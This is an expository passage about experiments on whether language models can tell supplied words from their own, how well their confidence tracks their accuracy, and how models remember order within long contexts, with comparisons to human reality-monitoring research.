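The result is more surprising because, during the first phase, each feedback message labeled the kind of pair the model had just completed. The conversation therefore included the source of every pair in writing, but on average the models did no better with these labels. Perhaps the labels confused them, since each one arrived in the same message as the next pair.

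The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved from 2.01 to 2.28, but the smallest Gemma fell to −0.95, which means that it was wrong much more often than right. It probably had some information about the source and attached it to the wrong label. Repeating whichever answer the feedback had just called correct would also make a model wrong more often than right, because each run had five words of each kind and that strategy would be right only four times in nine. But it would produce a score well above −0.95.

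Feedback also made copying errors more common, especially in the longer conversations.

In the second experiment, the models' confidence was almost no help in judging whether their answers were right. On the six-point scale, average ratings for right and wrong answers differed by 0.001. The models were very slightly more confident when right without feedback, and very slightly more confident when wrong with it. Ratings depended far more on which model had answered than on whether the answer was correct. In the first experiment, confidence had tended to be higher for correct answers.

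Llama 3.3 was most accurate with feedback and 10 pairs, but its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.34, where chance is 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the model being more confident about one kind of word than the other. Its confidence was more informative among supplied words alone. But a reader who didn't know which words were which would have done better to trust the less confident answers.

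### The same task in people

Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people a closely related task. The participants saw or heard well-known pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes with the second word missing so that they had to imagine it. They were then given the first word and asked whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or not encountered the pair. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

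The models' habit of answering "external" looks like the same bias. People may have it because they expect to remember thinking of a word, so when they don't, they attribute it to someone else. This "it-had-to-be-you" effect also appeared in the experiments on copied ideas. But people's answers also reflect real memory for the source, and their accuracy in tasks like this one is well above chance. Most of the models showed the bias but very little sign of such memory.

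People also remembered words they had imagined themselves better than words they had perceived. Their recognition scores, after subtracting false alarms, were 90% and 83%. The models had no comparable advantage for their own words once the test was delayed.

Feedback also seems to affect people and the models differently. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024) compared feedback about accuracy with feedback about speed. Accuracy feedback made people better at identifying the source of imagined words and at judging how well they had done on them. In the models, feedback raised accuracy on invented words but lowered it on supplied ones, and it made confidence less informative.

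### The conversation as an episode

A conversation in the context window is the closest thing a language model has to an episode. It has a beginning and an end, its messages come in a fixed order, and markers in the text show which ones the user wrote. After it ends, the model has no access to it unless another program saves it.

Until then the model has access to the exact words, but it doesn't always use them well. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1, since replaced by newer models, lists of 980 pairs that linked made-up objects to made-up locations, then asked whether further pairs had been on the list. Half of the further pairs were new combinations of an object and a location that had both appeared on it.

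GPT-4.1 recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs whether each object and location had appeared in one pair or in 20, the two extremes tested. But it also wrongly accepted 17% of the new combinations in the one-pair condition and 53% in the 20-pair condition. It became less accurate as the conversation grew, wrongly accepting 13% of the new combinations among the first 280 questions and 65% among the last 280.

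GPT-4.1 evidently still had access to the list, because at the end it could still tell studied pairs from new combinations, though less well. It behaved as though it recognized both parts of a new pair but had little information about whether they belonged together. A model could make the same mistake about which source a fact came from.

Other evidence shows that models can recover some information about an episode. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) put all of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* into the context windows of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. They then showed each model two 50-word passages and asked which came first. For comparison, they recruited 97 people from Goodreads who had finished the book within the past 30 days.

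People and models did about as well as guessing when the passages were close together, and improved as the distance grew. For passages far apart, the models were right at least 70% of the time. The smaller model's scores did not differ reliably from people's, and the larger model beat people at one range of distances.

A model might order the passages by working out the plot, or by using what it learned about the novel in training. To test this, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. The models did about equally well on the shuffled versions, which had no coherent plot and are unlikely to have been in the training data. The models must therefore have been using each passage's position in the text they were given.

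The researchers traced this ability to a single *attention head* in each model, a component that carries information forward from earlier tokens. Pink and colleagues gave the models a list of 60,000 random nouns and looked for a direction in each head's output that tracked how far into the list a word was. In one head, the same direction tracked position both when the model first read a passage and when the passage reappeared in the question. Removing that direction during the question cut accuracy by 10–15%, to nearly chance. In the smaller model, strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 9%. This direction resembles the training-order direction found in fine-tuned models, but it tracks position in the current text.

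This is good evidence that the models held a usable record of order, though their performance was modest. Removing one direction could bring the average close to chance only because the average was already not far above it. The human readers were also remembering a book they had finished up to a month earlier, while the models had the full text available.

The results are less contradictory than they look, because Llama 3.3, the only model that did well on the word pairs without feedback, belongs to the same family as the Llama 3.1 models that could order passages. The Gemma models may be worse at using their context in general, or the wording of the questions may have confused them. Ranjan and colleagues did not look inside any model, so they can't tell which explanation is right. The six models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of 2026 might do much better.

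### From the conversation to the training data

If a model can't identify who supplied a word a few messages ago, it seems unlikely to be able to identify where a passage appeared among trillions of training tokens. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because the conversation provides exact text and labeled speakers, while the weights usually provide neither.

A model's mistakes about who supplied which words in a conversation don't measure what its weights hold, because the two depend on different processes. Attention heads look things up in the conversation, while training adjusts the weights. A Gemma model that is wrong about who supplied the word "pillow" might still recite a sonnet from its training data and name the poet. Llama 3.3 could usually tell its own words from supplied ones, but that isn't evidence that it could say whether it had trained on a particular novel.

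The word-pair test also poses a different question, since the model has to say which of two parties produced a word that is certainly in the conversation. A user who asks "have you read this?" wants to know whether the model was trained on the text at all, and someone else wrote most of the text in a model's training data. A model could therefore be excellent at recognising its own words and still be unable to tell which books it had trained on.
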